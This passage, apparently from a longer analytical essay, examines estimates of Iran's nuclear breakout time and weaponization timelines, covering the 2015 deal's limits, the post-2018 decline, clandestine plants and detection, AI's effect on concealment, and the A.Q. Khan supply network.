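Iran would not have needed all its spare centrifuges anyway. Heinonen rates the IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them could do about as much work as all the IR-1s the deal allowed. If Iran had them running after two months, the remaining ten months' worth of work would take five months at double the capacity, for a total of seven. If reinstalling them took four months, the total would be eight.

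Kuperman's argument about the 20 percent uranium failed once the text of the deal was final. Allison and Samore had said that Iran would have to dilute this material or ship it abroad. The deal capped the whole stock at 300 kilograms of hexafluoride at 3.67 percent, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, so Iran could not keep a large reserve by storing it as a solid. Without the 20 percent uranium, Kuperman's method gives a breakout time of four months instead of three.

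The remaining dispute is over how much material a bomb needs. Kuperman is right that the IAEA's significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb. Brookings calls this his strongest argument, but doubts that Iran would risk war for its first bomb and then try to save material. Allison and Samore add that a first bomb would probably need more material than an expert would use. Iran Watch's figure of 20 kilograms is about halfway between the two positions and would shorten the official breakout time from a year to about nine months.

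Kuperman's estimate of three months was therefore too low, but the official estimate of a year was probably too high for a country willing to reinstall its best machines openly. If Iran needed the IAEA's benchmark amount and had the IR-2ms back in use within a few months, seven or eight months seems more realistic, plus whatever time it lost rearranging its cascades.

Kuperman wanted the spare centrifuges destroyed. Brookings replied that Iran would then have demanded the right to manufacture replacements for worn-out centrifuges. A legal centrifuge industry would have made it harder for intelligence agencies to spot purchases for a secret plant. Keeping the spares in a monitored warehouse made breakout time somewhat shorter than destroying them would have, but gave a better chance of finding hidden work.

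### What else the number leaves out

The one-year figure also depended on Iran continually diluting or exporting enriched uranium, because the permitted centrifuges would otherwise take its stock over the cap. FPRI warned that Iran could pretend to have a technical problem and let the stock grow. Any month in which Iran kept all its output would shorten its breakout time by about a month, because that month's enrichment would already be done. Heinonen raised a similar concern in 2016, estimating that if Iran kept the roughly 100 kilograms it was producing each month, its breakout time would fall to half a year within a few months.

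Another common objection is that no government would start a race for a single bomb. A country with only one weapon would have to test it to be sure that it worked, and would then have none left. International Crisis Group argues that a state would want at least two bombs' worth of material, which doubles the estimate.

Doubling is only a rough rule, however. By the figures above, Iran under the deal would have used up its stock on the first bomb and then needed about 15 months for the second. Samore estimated in 2022 that Iran could produce material for its first bomb in a few weeks but would need a few months for the next. A country with a large stock of 60 percent uranium could produce enough for several bombs almost as easily as for one. Reporting the time for five bombs as well as the usual figure for one would show this difference.

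Official estimates also assumed that Iran would use plants that inspectors were already watching. An article in The National Interest (2014) objected that Iran had other options. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government considered secret plants the more likely route, but the official estimates did not cover them.

Breakout time does not measure intent either. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) points out that Iran's breakout time fell sharply after 2019 without any sign that its leaders had moved towards building a bomb. Iran told inspectors in advance which limits it would break and said it would reverse course in return for sanctions relief.

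### From a year to less than a week

The United States left the deal in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in stages. The table below shows how estimates of its breakout time changed.

| Date | Estimate | Who made or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2 to 3 months | US government |
| 2016 to early 2019 | about 12 months | US government |
| June 2020 | 3 to 6 months | Arms Control Association |
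| March 2022 | as little as one week | US State Department official |
| August 2022 | a few weeks | Samore |
| November 2024 | one week or less | Albright and colleagues |
| May 2025 | probably less than one week | US Defense Intelligence Agency |

Breakout time first fell sharply because Iran had more enriched uranium and more centrifuges. By June 2020 Iran had 1,088 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, more than three times the deal's limit, and was using several hundred advanced centrifuges. Analysts' estimates of breakout time varied by a factor of two, partly because they had much less data on the advanced centrifuges than on the IR-1.

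The second came mainly from higher enrichment. Iran resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and first reached 60 percent that April. By May 2022 it had 43 kilograms of 60 percent uranium hexafluoride, about two-thirds of what Samore thought it needed for a bomb. This may be why he estimated a breakout time of a few weeks, even though a State Department official had already estimated one week.

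Breakout time depends heavily on how enriched the starting uranium is. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) of the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could produce 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a week or less if it used its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium. It would need about a month and a half using only material enriched below 5 percent, and about five and a half months starting from natural uranium.

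By February 2025 Iran had installed centrifuges capable of about 58,800 SWU a year, roughly 14 times the capacity the deal allowed. A breakout would have needed only a fraction of that. In *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) considered a breakout using the 1,660 advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, an underground plant. They estimated that Iran could produce the first bomb's worth in less than a week and seven bombs' worth in a little over three weeks.

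The formula supports the first of these estimates. Albright and colleagues infer that each IR-6 does 5 SWU a year, so the Fordow machines could do 8,300 SWU a year. Iran Watch's figure for 60 percent material implies that producing 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from it takes about 140 SWU, which the Fordow machines could do in six days. Albright and colleagues put the breakout time at zero in a stricter sense, because they judged that Iran could make a cruder weapon from the 60 percent uranium without enriching it further.

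The Defense Intelligence Agency's *2025 Annual Threat Assessment* (2025) similarly estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to produce the material for its first device, while judging that Iran almost certainly was not producing nuclear weapons. The Miami Herald later reported that intelligence agencies thought Iran would need around three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb. These were the assessments just before Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

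Breakout time had become a poor guide to Iran's progress by then. The official estimate barely changed between March 2022 and May 2025, but over roughly the same period Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium hexafluoride grew from 43 to more than 400 kilograms. By Samore's measure, Iran had too little for one bomb in 2022 and enough for about seven by 2025. Once the time for a first bomb is down to a week, the number of bombs a country could make in a month is a better measure of the threat.

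Returning to the deal's limits would not have restored the one-year breakout time. State Department officials accepted this while the Biden administration was trying to revive the deal. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* cites what Iran had learned from enriching to 60 percent and running advanced centrifuges. Iran could export uranium and dismantle centrifuges, but it would still know how to build and run better ones.

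*Coming Up Short* estimates that breakout would take four to five months if Iran started at the deal's original limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium, then added six cascades a month of centrifuges that each do 6 SWU a year. Starting with no centrifuges or enriched uranium would extend this only to six or seven months. Both estimates assume that Iran has the advanced centrifuges ready to install. Breakout would take longer if it had to manufacture them first or had lost the factories that make them.

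## Adding the time to build and deliver a weapon

At the end of breakout time, a state that enriches uranium has enough weapons-grade material for a bomb, but the material is still a gas. The state must convert it into metal parts, make the rest of the device and assemble the weapon. The Arms Control Association estimates in its guide to breakout calculations that Iran would have needed "several months or longer" to do this and fit the weapon to its delivery system.

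Converting the material to metal is one of the shorter steps. The IAEA's figure of one to three weeks applies to a state with working facilities and a tested process. Most of the time in published estimates is for designing and making the device.

A state must also decide whether to test. The Arms Control Association notes that earlier nuclear powers usually carried out several large test explosions, especially to perfect the smaller, lighter designs that missiles need. Other countries would very likely detect an Iranian test. Skipping it would save time and avoid that risk of detection, but Iran would then be relying on a weapon that might not work.

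Delivery by missile takes longer still, because the warhead has to be small and light enough for the missile to carry. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* estimates that Iran could test or deploy a crude weapon within six months but would need a year or two to put weapons on ballistic missiles. Albright (2022), in *Iran Building Nuclear Weapons*, also estimates six months for a crude weapon, and two years for a missile warhead, including the time to build facilities to produce more of them. Iran could still use a crude weapon politically by testing it underground, planning to deliver it without a missile, or merely hinting that it existed, as Pakistan did in the 1980s.

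Adding these times together can overstate the total. Albright thinks Iran would probably work on a crude weapon and a missile warhead at the same time, in which case the warhead would be ready after two years rather than two and a half.

### Steps in sequence or in parallel

The same question arises for material and device work. If a state does one after the other:

time to a weapon = breakout time + device work + final steps

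If it starts both on the day of the decision:

time to a weapon = the longer of breakout time and device work + final steps

In either case, the final steps are converting the material to metal parts and assembling the weapon, because a state cannot make the parts before it has the material.

Suppose device work takes 12 months and the final steps take one month. The table shows the time to a weapon for states with breakout times of 12 months and one month.

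| When the state does the device work | Breakout time of 12 months | Breakout time of 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | 13 months | 2 months |
| In parallel with enrichment | 13 months | 13 months |
| After enrichment | 25 months | 14 months |

Shortening breakout time by 11 months gives a state a bomb 11 months sooner if it has already finished the device work or does that work after breakout. If it does both at the same time, the shorter breakout makes no difference, because the state would still be waiting for the device.

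US estimates for Iran assumed that it could produce the fissile material and do the device work at the same time. When the nuclear deal was concluded in 2015, intelligence agencies thought that Iran would need a year for the device work, according to the Congressional Research Service. The deal's limits also gave it a breakout time of a year, so the agencies' total was about one year instead of two. By spring 2022 breakout time had fallen to as little as a week, but a State Department official still put the device work at about a year. On the same assumption, the total was still about a year.

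Other countries could expect less warning than before. With a breakout time of 12 months, the state in the example has to start enriching at once, in view of inspectors, or its bomb will be late. With a breakout time of one month, it can work on the device in secret for 11 months and enrich only in the twelfth. If nobody detects the device work, other governments have two months' warning instead of 13. Albright expects that in a rushed programme Iran would also work on the device first and divert its enriched uranium late.

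### Harney's schedule of 196 tasks

A real weapons project has many more than two strands of work. Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, modelled one from uranium ore concentrate to final assembly. They estimated the time, labour, energy and money each task would take, at a normal pace and at a faster one, and identified which tasks had to be finished before others could start. They then used standard project-management tools to calculate the earliest date the state could finish.

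This method also identifies the critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the finishing date. A delay to any task on this path delays the whole project, while a short delay elsewhere may not. In a talk at Stanford, *Anatomy of a Project to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, Harney (2007) presented the work as preparation for comparing ways to stop such a project.

Sagan reports the main results:

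| Scenario | Time |
|---|---|
| Six weapons at a normal pace | 338 weeks (6½ years) |
| Six weapons in a crash programme | 260 weeks (5 years) |
| First weapon, if the state already has a prototype enrichment plant | 216 weeks (just over 4 years) |

The crash programme saves less than a quarter of the time. In the third scenario, Iran leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and races for a bomb, which takes about four times as long as the US government's estimate of a year.

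Sagan's objection that the model is based on American practice applies to several long tasks in the schedule, including finalising the design (40 weeks), running one set of component tests (24 weeks) and using a mock-up to check that the weapon fits its delivery vehicle (another 24 weeks). A state could shorten much of this work by using one of the bomb designs sold on the black market.

But American habits can't explain the whole gap. Even if all three of those tasks were on the critical path of the 216-week schedule, dropping them would save 88 weeks and leave about two and a half years. Much of the rest probably comes from the starting point. Harney's team assumed the state had only a prototype enrichment plant, whereas Iran had thousands of working centrifuges by 2015. They also assumed that the state had done no secret work in advance, which is Sagan's other main objection, but Iran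 had done such work.

### What Iran had already done

In the late 1990s senior Iranian officials decided to make nuclear weapons and test one underground. The evidence is in an archive that Israeli agents took out of Iran in early 2018. A team from Harvard's Belfer Center examined parts of it. The decision led to the Amad Plan, which was meant to produce five weapons and prepare an underground test site by early 2004, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Pathway to a Nuclear Weapon under the Amad Plan* (2019).

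According to Iran Watch, Iran's coordinated weapons programme ran from 1999 to 2003, so the plan allowed roughly five years for five weapons. This is close to Harney's crash schedule, but Iran would have missed its deadline. Albright writes that Iran was still years from being able to make weapons-grade uranium when it halted the plan in late 2003. At that point, enrichment determined how soon Iran could have a weapon. Two decades later, Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in a week, and building the device would have taken longer.

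Experts disagree about how much of the device work Iran had finished. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It judged that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. It had no credible indications of any such work after 2009. Albright, by contrast, writes that by late 2003 Iran had completed most of the weaponization tasks, or was well on the way to completing them, and that successor organisations kept many of the staff together and worked on the remaining problems.

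Albright could use the archive, which the IAEA did not have in 2015. Shortly after Israel revealed the archive, an IAEA (2018) spokesperson restated the agency's findings and added that the work after 2003 had not been part of a coordinated effort. In the Belfer team's report, *The Iran Nuclear Archive*, Arnold, Bunn and colleagues say the documents do not establish what plan, if any, Iran has had for nuclear weapons since the halt.

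Even by Albright's account, some important development work remained, and Iran had abandoned or never finished several facilities. The Congressional Research Service adds that, according to IAEA reports, Iran does not yet have a viable weapon design and may lack experience in making uranium metal. The evidence therefore places Iran somewhere between starting from nothing and having a device that lacks only the uranium, which is a wide range.

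For years, US intelligence agencies reported that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed to produce a testable nuclear device. In July 2024, the office that oversees the agencies left this statement out of its report to Congress. It wrote instead that some of Iran's activities "better position it to produce a nuclear device" if it decides to build one (ODNI, 2024).

The report did not describe these activities. VOA (2024) noted that press reports that summer had cited US and Israeli officials worried about computer modelling and metals research, both useful for building nuclear weapons. A US official told *The Wall Street Journal* that the agencies still did not believe Iran was building a bomb, according to The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances*. A second report, ODNI (2024), repeated that judgement for the period up to late September.

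The two judgements are compatible because a government can prepare for device work without having decided to build a weapon. Any work it finishes before the decision shortens the time needed afterwards. The new wording suggested that Iran was moving towards the top row of the example table, but it gave no measure of how far, so analysts could not convert it into a number of months.

### How long the device would have taken

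Before the June 2025 strikes, estimates of the time Iran needed for weaponization ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch. Zhang (2024), in *Lessons from China*, estimated only three to five weeks, based on China's experience in the 1960s. The table includes estimates of the device work alone and of the whole time to a weapon.

| Date | What Iran would have at the end | Estimate | Who made it |
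|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | a testable device (device work only) | 1 year | US intelligence agencies |
| June 2020 | a bomb | about 2 years | Israeli assessment, leaked to the press |
| April 2022 | a testable device (device work only) | about 1 year | US State Department official |
| December 2022 | a crude weapon | 6 months | Albright |
| December 2022 | a missile warhead and a production line | 2 years | Albright |
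| March 2023 | "an actual nuclear weapon" | several months | General Mark Milley |
| December 2024 | a bomb, starting with the material in hand | 3 to 5 weeks | Zhang |
| Before June 2025 | a bomb, including the material | 3 to 6 months | US intelligence agencies |

Estimates vary in large part because some are for a crude weapon and others are for a missile warhead. Those for a crude weapon are mostly six months or less, while those for a warhead are a year or more. *Iran Is Developing Plans for Faster, Cruder Weapon, U.S. Concludes* (Sanger and Barnes, February 2025) reported that Iranian scientists were exploring an older type of design that might take a few months but would be too large for a ballistic missile. US and Israeli officials had been estimating one to two years. The cruder design may explain why the US estimate just before the strikes, which the Miami Herald reported, was only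 three to six months.

The estimates also differ partly because they assume different amounts of prior work. The State Department's estimate of a year allowed for gaps in Iran's knowledge and assumed the fastest reasonable way to fill them. Zhang's estimate of three to five weeks starts only when Iran has enough weapons-grade uranium, according to a passage quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Response to Bulletin Iran article*. The IAEA allows one to three weeks just for making the metal parts, so Zhang's estimate is plausible only if almost everything else is ready, and it is better read as an estimate of the final steps.

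Some of the disagreement can't be resolved because Milley, then the most senior US military officer, gave Congress his estimate without explaining his assumptions. A few months to a year seems a reasonable estimate of the time Iran would have needed before the strikes to build a crude weapon, depending mostly on how much work it had already done in secret. A missile warhead would more likely have taken one to two years.

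### Why analysts still quote the material figure

It seems odd that governments and journalists kept quoting breakout time if the device was the slower part. The usual defence is that they can measure it. Inspectors can count centrifuges and weigh uranium at declared plants, and anyone with their reports can calculate the breakout time. Iran Watch points out that device work needs only laboratory-sized facilities, and it can take place anywhere. Negotiators could also change breakout time. A State Department official called it "a useful metric to help quantify" US goals in the talks, and no similar formula exists for a weapons team's skills.

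Breakout time is easy to measure, but it is not a good guide to how long a weapon would take. In 2015 breakout time and the official estimate of device work happened to be about a year each. By 2022 breakout time had shrunk to a week, while the estimate was unchanged. Anyone who took that week as the time to a bomb would have underestimated it by a factor of about fifty. The Arms Control Association warns that this confusion makes the danger look more immediate than it is and can help to justify a military strike.

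Some device work can also be detected. US agencies noticed enough to change their wording in 2024, and that August an ODNI spokesperson said they could detect an Iranian effort to build a weapon. But such intelligence can be late and incomplete. Israel obtained the Amad archive more than 14 years after Iran halted the plan, and experts who have read it still disagree about how much work was left.

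A stronger argument for breakout time is that it helps measure how much warning other governments would have. Once a state has moved weapons-grade uranium to a secret site, they may be unable to find it, so enrichment at a monitored plant may be their last clear chance to act. They might still have months before the weapon was finished, but would have to spend them looking for the material. The fall in Iran's breakout time from a year to a week therefore mattered a great deal, even if its time to a weapon stayed the same.

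Breakout time is also the minimum time to a weapon for a state that makes its own material, since it cannot finish a bomb before it has enough. For Iran in early 2025, this minimum was about a week, while estimates of the time to a usable weapon ran from a few months to two years. An analyst who quotes the week should give a separate time range for the device, specify whether it means a crude weapon or a missile warhead, and state how much work the range assumes is already done. Even the minimum is reliable only if inspectors know about all of the state's enrichment plants and uranium.

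## Allowing for hidden facilities

The breakout times given so far assume that the state uses plants the inspectors know about. They can be correct and still not cover the path the state is more likely to take. Producing weapons material at monitored plants is fast, but other governments will probably notice. In a sneakout, the state produces the material at a secret plant instead. This takes much longer because the state has to build the plant first, but other governments may not notice until the material exists.

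### Warning time

The warning that other governments would get can be worked out for a secret plant in the same way as for an open dash:

warning time = time to material − time to detection

Detection time and production time are both counted from the decision to build a bomb. If detection takes longer than producing the material, there is no warning. The first two rows below use Heinonen's estimate that inspectors would notice an undisguised dash within about two weeks. The last two use invented figures for a secret plant.

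| Route | Time to material | Time to detection | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open dash under the 2015 deal | 12 months | 2 weeks | 11½ months |
| Open dash in May 2025 | under 1 week | 2 weeks | none |
| Secret plant, found during construction | 4 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Secret plant, found after it has run for a year | 4 years | 5 years | none |

A slow route can therefore give less warning than a fast one. By 2025 even an open dash by Iran might have given no warning. Samore noted in 2022 that inspectors still had regular access to the enrichment plants but had lost the daily access the deal required.

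Other governments may detect a dash but be unable to track its progress. A Washington Institute paper on clandestine breakout predicts this outcome for Iran, because Iran would block access to any undeclared sites involved. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute also describes a mixed route, in which Iran enriches uranium partway at a known plant and finishes at a secret one.

Iran Watch assumes that a hidden project is more likely to be detected the more conspicuous it is and the longer it lasts, since each extra day is another chance for an insider to talk or someone to make a mistake. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance each year of finding a project, it has a 41 percent chance of staying hidden for four years and a 33 percent chance of staying hidden for five. A state that already holds highly enriched uranium needs less time and fewer facilities, so a large stock reduces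 the expected warning from a sneakout as well as from an open dash.

### How secret sites came to light

Five well-known cases show how outsiders have learned of secret nuclear sites:

| Site | Exposed | How far it had got | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment programme | 1991 | some enrichment, but too little for a bomb | IAEA inspectors, after the Gulf War |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | August 2002 | under construction | an exiled Iranian opposition group |
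| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | 2007 | nearly complete | Israeli intelligence |
| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | September 2009 | not yet enriching | the US, British and French governments |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | November 2010 | complete and, according to North Korea, running | North Korea itself |

Iraq was the inspectors' worst failure. They had been visiting its declared sites for years, and some of the secret work went on at a site they knew. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, write that safeguards largely missed the programme. Its full extent emerged only after Iraq lost a war and had to accept far more intrusive inspections.

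Iran's two plants came to light much earlier in their development. Acton (2014) writes in *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?* that when the exile group Mujahedin-e Khalq exposed Natanz, Iran was running one secret facility in Tehran and building two more at Natanz. Samore dates the first working cascade at Natanz to 2006, nearly four years later. The delay was partly political, since Iran suspended much of its nuclear work after the exposure.

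Iran resumed tunnelling at Fordow in 2006 but did not declare the plant until September 2009, when Western governments were about to reveal it. Their intelligence agencies already knew about it, so measuring to the date of public exposure overstates how long detection took.

According to Hansen's *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011), the United States relied heavily on Israeli intelligence about Syria. Israel bombed Syria's reactor before the IAEA could inspect it. The agency's head later called this deeply regrettable, although Hansen doubts that Syria would have let inspectors in.

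North Korea is the clearest case of a country whose enrichment plant outsiders did not expose before it was finished. The United States had accused it of pursuing enrichment since 2002, but North Korea had already completed the Yongbyon plant when it showed it to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. His hosts said the plant held 2,000 centrifuges and they had started building it in April 2009, the month North Korea expelled international inspectors. Hecker concluded that they must have made or bought many of the centrifuges earlier. A state that already has centrifuges can set up a plant much faster than one that has to make them first.

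### What the record leaves out

These cases can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because a list of exposed sites leaves out any that nobody has found. In four cases, a site was exposed before the state had enough material for a bomb, but outsiders might be catching nearly every attempt or only the careless ones.

Acton, by contrast, points to the six countries that the IAEA has found in violation of their nonproliferation commitments: Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Romania and Syria. All six hid activities they should have reported, and none openly diverted declared material that inspectors were watching. The lack of diversions is better evidence than the number of secret sites, since inspectors would probably have noticed a diversion. But it doesn't show that states would avoid declared plants if inspections were weaker.

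Estimators can also infer programmes that don't exist. Before the 2003 invasion, US intelligence misjudged the state of Iraq's weapons programmes, partly because it relied on sources it could not check, such as "Curve Ball", an informant run by German intelligence. An analyst who assumes a secret plant whenever evidence is missing could make the same mistake.

South Africa shows how accurately inspectors can reconstruct past production when a country cooperates fully. After it announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its six bombs, the IAEA interviewed staff and used the enrichment plant's records to recalculate its daily output. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, the result matched the declared stock of highly enriched uranium to within 25 kilograms, or about 5 percent. The IAEA found no sign of missing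 material, but the margin was close to one significant quantity, so even this unusually open investigation could not account for every kilogram.

### Looking for undeclared work

After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places than ordinary safeguards do. The agency's board approved the model text in 1997. Iran applied the protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, and again under the nuclear deal until February 2021, but never ratified it. The agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities unless Iran applies the protocol again, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

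Another rule, modified Code 3.1, requires a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version normally required this only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, so inspectors could learn of a plant years after construction began and only six months before it could start operating. Iran stopped applying the modified version in February 2021.

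Even a declared plant may remain unverified. Iran told the IAEA about a planned enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, the day Israel's attack began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Satellite images show activity at Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site in Iran, but inspectors don't know what is happening inside, according to Ynet's *IAEA detects new activity at Iran’s fortified Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site* (2026).

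The 2015 deal gave inspectors a way to detect a secret plant without knowing where to look. They tracked uranium ore concentrate, the raw material for enrichment, and monitored the production of two essential centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. A secret plant needs both uranium and centrifuges, so either might have shown up as a gap in the accounts. For centrifuges, the sum is:

unaccounted-for centrifuges = number made − number installed at declared plants − number known to be broken or in storage

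Inspectors with access to the plants can count the installed centrifuges, but they can know how many Iran has made only if they have monitored production continuously. Iran ended this monitoring in February 2021 and removed the remaining surveillance equipment in June 2022. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) concludes that the agency will not be able to restore its continuous record of centrifuges, their parts or uranium ore concentrate.

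According to Iran Watch, the number of advanced centrifuges at Iran's declared plants rose by about 13,300 between February 2021 and May 2025. If Iran made 10 percent more than it installed, it would have had over 1,300 spare. By Iran Watch's assumptions about output, these could do about 6,100 SWU a year, about one and a half times the total the deal allowed Iran. Once Iran had a plant ready to run them, they could produce enough material for one bomb in about eight months from natural uranium, or in about a week from uranium enriched to 60 percent.

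The 10 percent is an illustration, and the true figure could be zero or much higher. This uncertainty will affect every later estimate, because inspectors can count only the centrifuges they find, which may not be all that Iran has made. Heinonen argued before the deal that inspectors needed a baseline count of all the centrifuges in the country. Setting a new baseline would now depend heavily on Iran's records and on interviews with its staff.

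### Was sneakout always the main risk?

Acton argued in 2014 that US negotiators were too concerned with breakout. He thought the IAEA monitored declared plants so well that Iran would almost certainly choose a secret one if it decided to build a bomb. He wanted the United States to accept more centrifuges in return for better monitoring. Under his proposal, inspectors could take environmental samples from any public place, interview scientists without minders, and track the non-nuclear materials used to make centrifuge feedstock.

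Samore agrees that a successful sneakout would be safer for Iran than a breakout, because Iran could have a small arsenal before anyone intervened. Iran planned to use Fordow this way in its earlier weapons programme. But he thinks another attempt would probably fail. A secret plant would take years to build, and the leaks, sabotage and assassinations of scientists suggest that foreign agencies have thoroughly penetrated Iran's programme. He argues that after 2018 Iran chose a third course, which he calls "creep out", by gradually expanding its declared plants while inspectors watched.

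The best reply to fears of sneakout is that a covert plant needs uranium, machines and people, all of which inspectors can try to trace. The National Academies consider human sources the surest way to find hidden stocks, because a government can never be certain that everyone involved will stay loyal. They suggest that states could require citizens to report violations and guarantee immunity to those who do.

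R. Scott Kemp's work weakens the part of this reply about machines. His 2014 article on centrifuges, as summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries to argue that nearly all states could make a basic model without foreign help or export-controlled materials. If he is right, watching international trade could miss a programme entirely. Sampling the environment for traces may not detect it either. In his review *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), Kemp found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system for detecting secret programmes this way, and he expected long-term verification to need other methods.

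A state that can eventually make centrifuges may still need a long time to do so. The countries that succeeded took 14 years on average, according to figures Sagan cites, which gives informants and intelligence agencies many chances to expose the program. Kemp's argument is most worrying when a state already makes centrifuges and no longer lets inspectors watch.

Acton was probably right that a country under close inspection would prefer a secret plant. But he was too willing to concede on centrifuge numbers, because a large declared programme can make an open breakout too quick for inspectors to report. The 2015 deal included both limits on declared plants and a search for hidden ones, which protect against different routes to a bomb.

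### Whether new technology favours hiding or finding

Allison and Herzog model how new technology might change the chance of a secret weapons programme going undetected over ten years. They are particularly interested in AI, which could replace some of the expertise a weapons programme needs but could also help analysts search satellite images and trade data. They give concealment and detection a score each and subtract one from the other:

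advantage of concealment = concealment score − detection score

In the model, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, and this 30-point lead makes detection almost certain. The chance of detection falls to 55 percent when the scores are equal and never goes below 10 percent.

The concealment score rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. At first it doubles about every three years in the "Limited AI" scenario, about every two years in "Disruptive AI", and every seven months in "Transformative AI". Detection improves in steps, because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis. It gains 9 points over the decade in the standard case and 32 in a "moonshot" with large early investment.

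Allison and Herzog assume a 5 percent chance each year that some country starts a secret programme. In one version, this rate can rise to 20 percent once concealment is far ahead of detection, because more countries are tempted to try. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years.

| Scenario | Standard detection | Moonshot | Standard, more countries tempted | Moonshot, more countries tempted |
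|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | under 1% | 16% | under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection therefore helps a great deal if concealment improves slowly, but much less if concealment improves very fast. In the fastest case, Allison and Herzog recommend controlling the technology itself and trying to reduce countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

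The assumptions largely determine these results. With standard upgrades, detection never scores above 59, while concealment can reach 120, so concealment must eventually overtake it. This happens after a little over six years even in the Limited AI scenario. Faster AI progress also speeds up concealment but not detection. If AI helped inspectors as much as it helped those hiding from them, the fastest scenario could look very different.

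The assumed rate of attempts matters too. Allison and Herzog support their 5 percent rate partly by counting clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991. They count four, or two if they leave out programmes that began before 1991, and two gives a rate of about 6 percent a year. But a count of discovered programmes misses any that stayed hidden. If outsiders had found only half of the programmes, the true rate would be about 12 percent a year.

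Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast, and its percentages depend too heavily on invented scores to be used in an estimate for a particular country. Its most useful result is that when concealment is improving quickly, bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years reduces the risk more than doubling the upgrade's size does. Governments have rarely acted that early. The IAEA, for example, approved the Additional Protocol six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's programme.

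## Allowing for purchased technology: the A.Q. Khan network

A secret enrichment plant takes years to set up, partly because the state usually has to develop centrifuges first. From the late 1980s, Iran, Libya and North Korea tried to shorten this work by buying from a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who headed Pakistan's enrichment laboratory. The time they saved is the best available guide to how much to shorten an estimate when a state can buy technology instead of developing it.

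### What the network sold

Khan had worked at a Dutch plant belonging to Urenco, a European enrichment company. In 1975 he took centrifuge designs and lists of parts suppliers to Pakistan (Braun and Chyba, 2004, *Proliferation Rings*). Pakistan's industry could not make everything the machines needed, so Khan bought parts abroad. He later sold centrifuge technology to other countries with help from some of the same suppliers.

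The network offered design information, centrifuges, whole enrichment plants and a nuclear weapon design, according to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Nuclear Black Markets*, a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research group, gives a fuller assessment, which its editor presented to the US Congress. In it, Fitzpatrick (2007) says that no other supplier could provide nearly everything needed to produce highly enriched uranium. He still rejects the popular comparison with a nuclear "Wal-Mart", because as far as anyone knew the network sold only enrichment technology and related weapon designs and offered no help with plutonium.

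It is still unclear how much the Pakistani government knew. Albright concludes that the centrifuge transfers to North Korea had some high-level support, but that those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not.

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They tracked one consignment from the factory, which led to the interception in October 2003 of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying parts for several thousand centrifuges to Libya. Libya renounced its weapons programme that December and told inspectors what it had bought. Khan confessed in early 2004. By mid-2007 about 40 people had been publicly linked to the network, but only a handful were in prison.

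### How long the buyers took

The table includes Pakistan, which started with the same designs.

| Country | First designs or parts | Result | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1975 | highly enriched uranium, 1985–86 | 10 to 11 |
| Iran | 1987 | first working cascade at Natanz, 2006 | 19 |
| Libya | 1991 | no complete cascade when it gave up in 2003 | nearly 13, without success |
| North Korea | about 1998 | plant with 2,000 centrifuges, shown to visitors in 2010 | about 12 |

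Some of these dates are uncertain. Khan later claimed that Pakistan was producing weapons-grade uranium by 1982, and North Korea may have enriched uranium somewhere else before 2010.

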